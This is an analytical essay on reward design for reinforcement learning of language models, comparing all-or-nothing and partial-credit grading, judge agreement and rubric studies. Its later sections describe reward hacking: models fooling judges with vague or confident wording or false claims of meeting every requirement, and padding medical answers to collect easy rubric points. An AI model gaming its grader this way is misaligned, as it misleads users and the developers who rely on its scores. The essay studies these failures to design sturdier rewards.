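*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on three rewards, with three runs each: exact match, word-level F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a properly formatted answer. The share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks averaged 9.2% before training. It rose to 27.1% with exact match, 30.5% with F1, and 30.7% with F1 and the minimum. The exact-match reward came last in all three sets of runs, even though the test measured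 exact matches.

The extra failures came mostly from searches that never ended. On questions that need several facts, the model trained on exact match ran out of space or otherwise failed to finish 22.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other two models. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, it was slightly more accurate than the others. Under exact match, a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so a model that is usually wrong gains little reward by stopping to answer.

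The comparison is limited because the reported scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on the test questions, and one exact-match run caught up considerably when it trained for longer. Using only five rollouts per question also produced more groups with no successes than 16 would have. Earlier studies of larger models had conflicting results. F1 worked better at 7 billion parameters in one study, but worse at 3 billion and above in another because the agents stopped giving final answers.

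A more accurate verdict may matter more than partial credit here. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced word-level F1 with a right-or-wrong verdict from an inexpensive language model. Over three runs each, the 7-billion-parameter agent did clearly better with the verdict. The verdict gave no partial credit, but the judge could accept a correct answer in different words and reject a wrong one that shared most of its words with the reference. The final test also used a language model's right-or-wrong verdict, which favored the agent trained on one.

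### When half a task is worth less than none

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database and stops halfway. If another agent can carry on from the last record copied, half the work is done and half credit is fair. If the database automatically undoes an incomplete transfer, the company is back where it started and the attempt was worth nothing. But if the agent deleted each old record after copying it, and both systems are still taking orders, neither database has a full list of customers and the company is worse off than if the agent had never begun.

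An all-or-nothing reward gives zero in all three cases, and also to an agent that does nothing. An agent that will probably fail therefore loses nothing by trying and causing damage. To discourage damage, the reward for it has to be lower than the reward for leaving things alone. If a finished migration earns 1, an untouched database 0 and a damaged one −1, trying is worthwhile only if success is more likely than damage.

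Early in training, that may teach the model never to start, like the network in the maze that always retreated. If the model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and does damage in 50%, an attempt earns −0.3 on average, so doing nothing is the better choice. A developer could avoid this by having the model practice on copies where damage is penalized less, or on easier migrations first.

An agent can also lose progress during a task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) recorded partial scores while agents worked for hours. The average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end, but 65 of the 693 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at either 30 or 60 minutes. Rewarding each milestone when the agent first reaches it would miss such losses. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) credits every action that led to a completed milestone,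 even in a run that failed. That makes sense if milestones are permanent, such as finding a piece of information, but less sense if a later step can destroy the work.

Even an accurate measure of progress can be a poor reward. In an experiment in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding progress directly made the success rate rise and then fall, while the total reward kept increasing. The policy had learned to get a high reward on tasks it didn't finish. Rewarding changes in progress instead, with the potential-based method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced, kept training stable.

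*Tev* (2026) deals with several of these problems in one score. The score is 0 for an untouched workspace and reaches 1 only when a separate strict check accepts the result. It falls if the agent destroys finished work. No step can earn a higher share of its credit than the least complete step it depends on.

That last rule can still reward an agent for taking a hard-to-undo step too early. Suppose preparing the new database is worth 0.2, copying the records 0.5 and switching customers over 0.3. An agent that has prepared the database and copied half the records has 0.45. If it then switches everyone over, it also gets half the credit for that step and its score rises to 0.60, although half the customers have lost their accounts. Giving no credit for copying until every record has arrived would remove the reward for switching early, but it would also remove the credit for copying the first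 half. The designer could instead keep partial credit for copying and give credit for the switch only when the copy is complete.

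## Do graders agree more about the parts or about the whole?

All-or-nothing grading of a set of customer records works only if the grader can tell whether every record has arrived. Graders make mistakes about individual parts, and the aggregation rule determines how those mistakes affect the reward. Under all-or-nothing grading, a judge that is right about 95% of the parts can wrongly fail 40% of the perfect outputs.

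### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. If two judges each pass 90% of outputs at random, they agree 82% of the time, because both pass 81% of the outputs and both fail 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge passes an output. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the two judges in the example agree on 90% of outputs, kappa is 0.44. If each judge passed only half the outputs, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

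Kappa can also be alarmingly low when graders rarely disagree. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a language-model judge with human graders on college chemistry answers. On a criterion that nearly every student met, the judge matched the human graders 93.1% of the time, yet kappa was 0. A judge that passed every student would have done equally well, so these figures are almost no evidence of whether this judge could spot a failure.

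### Ten parts and two judges

Suppose two judges grade an output with ten parts. Each judge has a 5% chance of misjudging any given part, and mistakes are independent across judges and parts. The judges agree on a single part 90.5% of the time.

If all ten parts are correct, each judge passes the whole output with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Both judges pass it 36% of the time and both fail it 16% of the time, so they agree only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% rate for two coin tosses.

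A judge passes an output with one flaw only by missing that flaw and making no mistake on the other nine parts, which has a chance of $0.05 \times 0.95^9$, or about 3%. The judges agree on such an output 94% of the time, because they nearly always both fail it. With two flaws, the chance of a false pass drops to 0.2%.

All-or-nothing verdicts therefore produce few false passes and many false failures. Only flawless outputs can be falsely failed, so whether graders agree more about the parts or the whole depends on how good the outputs are. Early in training, when almost every output has a flaw, the two judges agree more about the whole. Later, when many outputs are perfect, they agree more about the parts. If half the outputs are perfect and half have one flaw, raw agreement is 90.5% on the parts and 73% on the whole. Kappa differs much less, at 0.45 on the parts and 0.37 on the whole, because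 most parts are correct and the judges would agree on most of them by chance.

Exact agreement is a poor test of fractional scores. The two judges give a perfect output exactly the same score only 46% of the time, but their scores differ by more than 0.1 only 11% of the time. For GRPO, it matters more whether a judge scores the better of two outputs higher. This is what happens when one of these judges compares a perfect output with one that has a single flaw:

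| Reward | Perfect output scores higher | Tie | Flawed output scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Fractional | 70% | 23% | 7% |

The all-or-nothing reward more often fails to separate the two outputs, but it puts them in the wrong order much less often.

### What the mistakes do to training

Suppose four of the 16 outputs in a group are perfect and the other 12 have one flaw each. An all-or-nothing judge with these error rates fails an average of 1.6 of the four perfect outputs, and training then makes those outputs less likely. However, the perfect outputs that pass gain more in total than the failed ones lose. In a large group with the same mix, a perfect output gets an average advantage of +1.12, compared with +1.73 from a judge that never errs. The fractional reward, with the same grading mistakes, gives it only +0.85. In this example, the all-or-nothing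 reward is the better training signal, even though it wrongly fails some perfect outputs.

All-or-nothing grading works less well when no output is perfect. If all 16 outputs have one flaw, an accurate judge fails them all, and training on them doesn't change the model. A judge that errs on 5% of parts has a 40% chance of passing at least one of these outputs. Any one output is unlikely to pass by mistake, but in such a group only mistaken passes earn positive credit.

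At the opposite extreme, the model has mastered the task. All 16 outputs are perfect, but the judge still fails about six of them. Passing outputs get about +0.8 and failing ones about −1.2, although there is no difference between them to learn from. The developer also sees a pass rate stuck near 60% and may conclude that the model has stopped improving. The fractional reward also produces random updates, because GRPO magnifies small differences between rewards, but its average of 0.95 gives a less misleading picture of progress.

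Random mistakes tend to cancel over many groups, but consistent ones don't. A judge that always misreads one requirement will fail every correct output under the all-or-nothing rule, as happened in VAREX when a reference value was wrong.

### When judges share their mistakes

Real judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each judge's mistakes are shared with the other. The two then agree on 72% of perfect ten-part outputs instead of 52%, but each still wrongly fails 40% of them. If they shared every mistake, they would always agree and still fail 40%. High agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate.

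Mistakes can also cluster within an output, which reduces false failures under the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a judge misunderstands one output in ten, gets half of that output's parts wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate on the parts is still 5%, but it wrongly fails only about 10% of perfect outputs. The error rate on parts isn't enough to predict the rate of false failures, so developers have to measure that rate on whole outputs.

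One common remedy is to let several judges vote. It makes a large difference whether they vote on each part or on the finished verdict. These are the results for three independent judges with the same 5% error rate:

| How the verdicts are combined | Perfect outputs that pass | Outputs with one flaw that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 3% |
| Majority vote on the whole output | 65% | 0.3% |
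| Majority vote on each part | 93% | 0.7% |
| A part passes if any judge passes it | 99.9% | 14% |

When judges vote on each part, the vote corrects most mistakes before the all-or-nothing rule can turn a single wrong grade into a failed output. Voting on the whole output is less effective because each judge has already failed 40% of the perfect outputs by then.

The benefit shrinks when judges share mistakes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which software agents look for faults in design proposals, uses three different language models as judges. Each model judges every criterion three times, and the score for the criterion is the median of the nine verdicts. Two people also graded a sample of 28 responses. A single judge's verdict matched one person's 91.3% of the time and the other's 88.5%. The majority of all nine verdicts raised this only to 92.4% and 89.7%, far less than voting would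 achieve if the mistakes were independent. (Some of the remaining mismatches are mistakes by the people, which no panel of judges can remove.)

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from a panel. Six judges scored agents' planned tool calls on aspects such as the choice of tools and the order of the calls. Their combined scores matched a rule-based program's scores no better than the best single judge's did, mainly because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

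In one clear case, agreement rose without better grading. When the judges could see a reference answer, they gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.42. Without the reference, agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.56, but the prompt in that condition told the judges to give full marks by default, which made their verdicts more alike. On hard tasks attempted by the smallest agent model, the judges' scores had an average match of 76% with the program's when they saw the reference and 71% when they didn't.

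### What examiners found

Examiners face the same trade-off when they choose between a conjunctive rule, which requires a pass in every component, and a compensatory rule. Möltner and colleagues estimated how dependable the pass/fail decisions were for 147 Heidelberg medical students who had to pass all three components. Each component was fairly precise, with a reliability above 0.75, where 1 means no measurement error.

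As in the arithmetic for two judges, requiring a pass on every component reduced wrongful passes and increased wrongful failures. About a third of the students who lacked the required knowledge in a subject would pass that component, but only 17% of those who lacked it in any subject would pass all three. However, 3.5% of competent students would fail overall, compared with at most 2% on a single component. Few students lacked the required knowledge, so almost two-thirds of those who failed overall would be competent.

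If the students took an equivalent set of examinations, 94.7% would get the same overall result. Kappa was only 0.47, however, because nearly everyone passes, which makes chance agreement high. The conjunctive rule is not the cause, since the single components had even lower kappas, from 0.33 to 0.41. Möltner and colleagues attribute the low values to the low failure rate, since most students who fail are just below the pass mark and can pass with a little luck.

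Students could also retake each component twice, which works like the rule of passing a part if any of three judges passes it. If students learned nothing between attempts, only 0.2% of the competent ones would fail in the end, but more than half of those who were not competent would pass.

The method behind these estimates comes from a 2007 dissertation by Douglas, *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*. In its simulations, adding up the scores gave dependable decisions under almost all conditions. The conjunctive rule gave more mixed results, and adding more tests affected each rule differently. Decisions were more dependable when the tests measured closely related abilities. This is to be expected, because people who do well on one related test tend to do well on the others, so fewer are borderline on just one.

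In *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021) make the stronger claim that a test gets worse at telling people apart as its designers add scales with separate cutoffs. In their main example, scores on each scale follow a bell curve, the cutoff is one standard deviation below average, and a person is unreliably classified if moving the cutoffs by 0.2 standard deviations could change the result. About 9% of people are unreliably classified with one scale and 16% with two unrelated scales, but only 10% with two scales that have a correlation of 0.85.

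A theorem shows that, among people who score within a set distance of the average on every scale, the share who are also close to the average overall falls to zero as the number of scales grows. With cutoffs two standard deviations either side of the average, about a quarter of this group is hard to distinguish from people outside it when there are four scales. With ten scales, that figure rises to about half if the scales are very closely related and about 90% if they are unrelated.

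In Kroc and Olvera Astivia's first example, which uses unrelated scales, the share of people whose result could change rises to about 24% at six scales and then falls to about 8% at 20, because by then most people fail by a wide margin. This doesn't support their conclusion that eventually nearly everyone is unreliably classified. Among people who pass, however, the share within 0.2 standard deviations of at least one cutoff rises from 6% with one scale to 23% with four and 48% with ten. Extra cutoffs therefore mainly make passes less reliable, and in training the outputs that pass are the ones that earn the reward.

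### How well judges agree in practice

Several recent papers measure how often graders agree about single criteria. *SLR-Eval* and *Autorubric* compare different graders. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5.5 judge the same answers three times.

| Source | Graders compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | Two people | 89.6% | 0.75 |
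| *SLR-Eval* | One judge and one person | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| *SLR-Eval* | Nine verdicts from three models | 94.1% | 0.84 |
| Yazdani and colleagues | One model, asked repeatedly | 94.9% | 0.87 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Two models | 78.5% | 0.53 |
| Verma and colleagues | Six models, with a reference | 79.1% | 0.42 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the judges from the table, but it does show that the example's 5% error rate is too low for some tasks. In *SLR-Eval*, the judges agree more with one another than with people, which may be because they make some of the same mistakes.

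An *SLR-Eval* task has about 30 criteria, and the best agent scored only 0.447 out of 1, so an all-or-nothing rule would almost certainly have failed every response. The judges would then have agreed nearly perfectly about the whole while disagreeing about many of the parts, and their verdicts would have been useless for training. Their disagreements were concentrated in a minority of criteria. All nine verdicts were the same on 85.8% of criteria, compared with about 76% if the same number of disagreements had been spread at random. A developer could therefore improve consistency considerably by rewriting or dropping the criteria that caused disagreement.

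Rao and Callison-Burch's results give limited support to the idea that the all-or-nothing rule is safer when applied only to the most important criteria. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three research agents against 931 weighted criteria. The judges agreed on 74.2% of the verdicts on optional details (kappa 0.48), 80.9% on supporting points (0.57) and 80.8% on core findings (0.53). So core findings were easier to agree on than optional details, but no easier than supporting points.

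The judges also agreed least about the best agent. Kappa was 0.40 for the agent both judges ranked first and 0.65 for the one they ranked last. On core findings alone, it was 0.31 for the top agent. Weak reports often lack whole topics, which is easy to see, but with a good report the judges must decide whether a point is explained well enough. The simple arithmetic assumes that grading mistakes are equally likely on good and bad outputs, so it may understate how unreliable all-or-nothing verdicts are on the best ones.

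In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini passed a criterion that Claude failed. Gemini's overall pass rate was about 11 percentage points higher. That difference matters little under a fractional reward if the same judge grades the whole group, but an all-or-nothing rule compounds it across parts. A judge that passes 95% of correct parts passes about 60% of perfect ten-part outputs, while one that passes 85% of correct parts passes only about 20%. Changing the judge could therefore leave a workable training set with hardly any rewards.

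These results don't make partial credit dependable. Averaged over all 65 questions, the two judges ranked the three agents in the same order. On individual questions, they agreed on the full order only 15 times (23%), compared with about 17% expected by chance. GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, so its results depend on this kind of individual comparison. The outputs in a GRPO group also come from a single model and are usually more alike than reports by three different agents.

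Yazdani and colleagues found the same weakness when they scored each answer by the weighted share of criteria it met. About a quarter of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Among the rest, only 70.6% stayed in the same order when GPT-5.5 judged the criteria again, although it repeated 94.9% of its verdicts. The order is less stable than the verdicts because answers from the same model mostly meet the same criteria. Between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, so the order depends on the remaining criteria, which are harder to judge. GPT-5.5 repeated only 88.9% of its verdicts on criteria that the answering model met between 10% and 90% of the time.

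The study didn't test an all-or-nothing rule on these verdicts, but the earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate. If the inconsistencies were independent, GPT-5.5 would contradict itself on about 36% of perfect ten-part outputs. Its verdicts were more consistent in a larger sample, which would lower the figure to about 21%. Both figures count only inconsistencies from a judge with a fixed prompt, so they leave out any mistakes it makes every time.

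Grading errors distort partial credit most when they are concentrated on particular criteria. In a simulation, Yazdani and colleagues flipped verdicts on a fixed 30% of the criteria and compared the resulting advantages with those from the original verdicts. Even at the lowest error level tested, the similarity for a plain fractional reward fell from 100% to between 52% and 69%, depending on the dataset. Their alternative method of turning verdicts into a reward was somewhat more robust to this kind of error but less robust to errors spread evenly over all the criteria.

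### Fewer levels for each judgment

People who recommend pass/fail grading for its consistency often mean merging the levels of a single judgment. This can raise agreement, because a grader who finds it hard to choose between a 3 and a 4 may easily decide whether an answer is acceptable. Evidence for merging levels does not support an all-or-nothing reward over ten requirements, which can lower agreement because it requires many judgments to come out right at once.

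In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tried to make a language model give correct answers again after a prompt had misled it. Two people independently judged the results. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on a five-level scale and 0.68 when the levels were merged into two.

Judges often disagree over middle grades. The judges in *AgentJudgeBench* could give each aspect 0, 0.5 or 1, and between 94% and 97% of their disagreements involved a 0.5. In only about 1% of all comparisons did one judge give 0 and another give 1. Removing the middle grade wouldn't eliminate the other disagreements, because the judges would have to replace each 0.5 with 0 or 1 and could still choose differently.

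A badly defined middle grade can push agreement below chance. One chemistry question in *Autorubric* had separate criteria for full and partial explanations of the same point. On the partial criterion, the judge matched the human graders on only five of 32 answers, and kappa was −0.39. The judge usually gave credit where the graders had not. The graders may have treated the two criteria as alternatives, since a full explanation was worth about two points and a partial one about one. The judge was given one criterion at a time, so it could reasonably have marked a full explanation as also meeting the partial criterion.

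But lower exact agreement doesn't always mean a finer scale is worse. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label on 87% of yes/no judgments of factual accuracy, but on only 38% to 58% of judgments that used scales with several levels. On those scales, it was within one step of the label 85% to 93% of the time. A grader that is usually within one step can still tell an excellent answer from a poor one, and often from a mediocre one.

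Finer marks are especially useful for choosing between long answers that all have some faults. ProofGrader, a 2025 system, marks mathematical proofs from 0 to 7, the same scale used in QED-Nano's training. When it chose the best of 16 proofs for each problem, human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points. A simple pass/fail grader's choices averaged 2.48, and the best possible choices would have averaged 4.62. A pass/fail grader can't rank two proofs that both pass or both fail, so it often has to choose at random. ProofGrader also had a reference solution and a marking scheme to help it, so the scale doesn't account for the whole gap.

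Graded marks still need to be accurate. On QEDBench, a 2026 benchmark of university-level proofs, several language models gave higher marks than human experts did. GRPO cancels this error if a judge adds the same amount to every proof's mark. But if the developer turns the marks into pass or fail, the extra marks lift some faulty proofs over the pass mark, and training then rewards them as fully as correct ones.

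## Which kind of grading is easier to game?

A grader's mistakes do more harm once a model learns to cause them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that training with pass/fail grading maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, so an accepted wrong answer counts as much as a right one.

The two grading rules reward different tricks. Suppose a reply has ten requirements, and vague or confident wording gives the model a 20% chance of getting a missed requirement past the judge. Under a fractional reward, this trick adds an average of 0.02 to the reward for each missed requirement. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it adds nothing unless it works on every missed requirement. The last column is for a trick that has a 20% chance of fooling the judge about the whole reply, such as a false claim that the reply meets every requirement.

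| Requirements missed | Average gain, fractional | Average gain, all-or-nothing | All-or-nothing, whole verdict fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.0016 | 0.20 |

Under all-or-nothing grading, a trick that fools the judge about one part of a reply earns almost nothing if many other parts are wrong. If only one part of a ten-part reply is wrong, the same trick earns ten times as much as it would under partial credit, so the incentive to use it grows as the model improves. A trick that fools the judge about every part earns the same reward however bad the reply is.

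When the reward is the sum of the scores for each requirement, a model can also raise it without fooling the judge, by skipping a hard requirement and making up the points on easy ones. Similarly, the mathematics model of Cheng and colleagues collected points for thinking steps without solving anything.

### How easy points replace hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is the most detailed study of this kind of compensation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of automatically generated rubrics with about 30 criteria per question. A judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met.

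They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, while Doubao-mini judged the answers during training.

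After training, the 4B model's coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and its answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The appropriateness score of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

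Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, which depends on the judge. With Doubao-lite, from the same model family as the training judge, the measured fall in appropriateness was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as the average physician does (an F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), but noticeably less well on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

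Grading by weighted sum can reward a model for favoring easy items. A reminder to drink water can earn as much credit as a correct decision about emergency care, and the model can produce the reminder almost every time.

### Paying only for complete groups

The method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups before training. The reward is

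$$R = \frac{W_1 s_1 + \dots + W_K s_K}{W_1 + \dots + W_K}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in group *k*, and $W_k$ is the total weight of those criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. ProRubric is therefore all-or-nothing within a group and gives partial credit across groups. It doesn't need the gates or dependency graphs that some other designs put between criteria.

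One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. ProRubric divides them into recognizing an emergency (59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the examination and tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). If the grader simply adds up the points for each criterion met, an answer that leaves out the urgent warning signs loses 10 points, or about 4% of the total. If each group is graded all-or-nothing and that criterion belongs to the emergency group, the answer loses all 59 points, or 25%.

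The researchers could see part of the difference before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Partly satisfy a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
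| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, dropping an answer's key advice and mentioning one extra medical term would raise its score by about 6 points, if the two effects are additive. Grouping removes most or all of the credit for the extra term, and the failure clauses penalize the needless test.

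Deleting the key advice still lowers the score only slightly under all three rewards, possibly because most of the untrained answers already failed the group that contained the advice and so had little credit left to lose. At this stage, grouping mainly reduces the reward for padding and does little to penalize omissions.

### What changed after training

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

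| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
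| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the full method recovered 38%. Coverage also rose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the finished models, which might have favored the method. But when another model wrote the groups for a single run, appropriateness changed by less than two points.

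The results don't show that strict conjunction caused the improvement, because giving each group one of four grades instead of pass or fail worked about as well, and so did asking the judge for a single score from 1 to 10. Under all these rewards, no criterion earns points by itself, and the judge considers more of the answer before giving a verdict. Even for the groups with the original wording, the judge gave one verdict per group, and no version multiplied separate verdicts together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of asking the judge a broader question.

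The single-group version is the closest to a pure all-or-nothing reward. About two-thirds of its groups of rollouts received identical rewards, which weakened the learning signal, yet it did much better than the weighted sum on appropriateness and slightly better on coverage. On this task, the weaker signal did less harm than the chance to collect easy points under the weighted sum.

Every version still ended below the untrained model on appropriateness. In a second set of runs, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 training steps under the weighted sum, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric. By step 300, the scores were 23.8 and 35.3, respectively. ProRubric still adds up credit across groups, so extra material still earns reward, and the model trained with it writes answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

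Ordinary fine-tuning did better on medical questions than any of these rewards. The researchers trained the same model to imitate answers selected by RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 41.1% to 36.0%. So a rubric can be safe for choosing among finished answers but a poor target for reinforcement learning, as was also true of process reward models in mathematics.

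### Shorter answers, new weights and a KL penalty

The trained answers are so long that length is an obvious suspect. Better weights or a stronger KL penalty might also have prevented the damage without any grouping. The researchers tried each of these:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
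| New weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't fully rule out length as a cause. But ProRubric's answers were even longer and considerably more appropriate, so length can't be the whole explanation.

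The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, these changes would have raised the critical criteria's share of the points from 13.5% to about 38%. In the ibuprofen example, a large enough weight on the warning put the replies in the right order. Here, most of the points were still available for non-critical criteria, and the model kept earning them.

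A strong KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but also about two-thirds of the gain in coverage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats this as a failure because the model has mostly stopped learning. Combining ProRubric with the weaker penalty looks more promising. Its answers were nearly as appropriate as those from the weighted sum with the stronger penalty, and its coverage gain was about twice as large.

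### Science, dialogue and writing

The same comparison in other subjects used four general criteria for appropriateness: whether an answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The first two columns of numbers show the change from the untrained model, and the last two show how much the weighted-sum reward changed when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers.

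| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for extra substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Science criteria often require a derivation, so a model can't satisfy them just by mentioning a term. Extra correct material still earned points, though, and the answers became less focused. Grouping the original criteria or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with an average of 7.5 for ProRubric. In science, then, rewriting the criteria seems to matter as well as changing how their scores are combined.

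Whether the science answers got worse depends on what the reader wants. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs because they were more complete, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answers in 90% of the pairs it could decide. On ResearchQA, a test of how thoroughly a model covers research questions, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. Compensation is less of a problem when a user wants as many relevant points as possible.

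In writing, appropriateness improved even with the weighted sum, and the researchers don't know why. The reward for extra substance was nearly as high as in medicine, so a developer who relied on the edits alone would have expected appropriateness to get worse.

### Are the criteria to blame?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had already found the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub rubrics, also with a weighted sum. A panel of three frontier models then compared the model trained with a strong verifier to the untrained model on medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85,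 relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics leave too much out. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about errors or unwanted content it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes the same view of rubrics and repairs defective ones before training.

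*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames aggregation instead, but an experiment in its appendix supports both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. These are the appropriateness scores:

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
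| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The added criterion recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 lost points under the weighted sum. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points without the added criterion and 17.1 with it. Both causes therefore seem real, and their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects (19.0 points).

Each of these figures is somewhat too high. The added criterion nearly matches what the test measures, and it accounts for between a sixth and a third of all the points. ProRubric's failure clauses are also partly new criteria, so the 8.9 points from grouping the original wording better measure the effect of aggregation alone. By that measure, the two causes have about equal effects in medicine.

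How easily a model can game a grader depends on both what the grader checks and how it combines the scores. No aggregation rule can penalize a fault that the grader never checks for. If the grader does check for a fault but sums the scores, a model can offset the penalty by earning points elsewhere. For example, if needless material loses 4 points but three easy additions earn 3 points each, the padded answer still comes out 5 points ahead. If needless material can fail the whole answer, the additions earn nothing.

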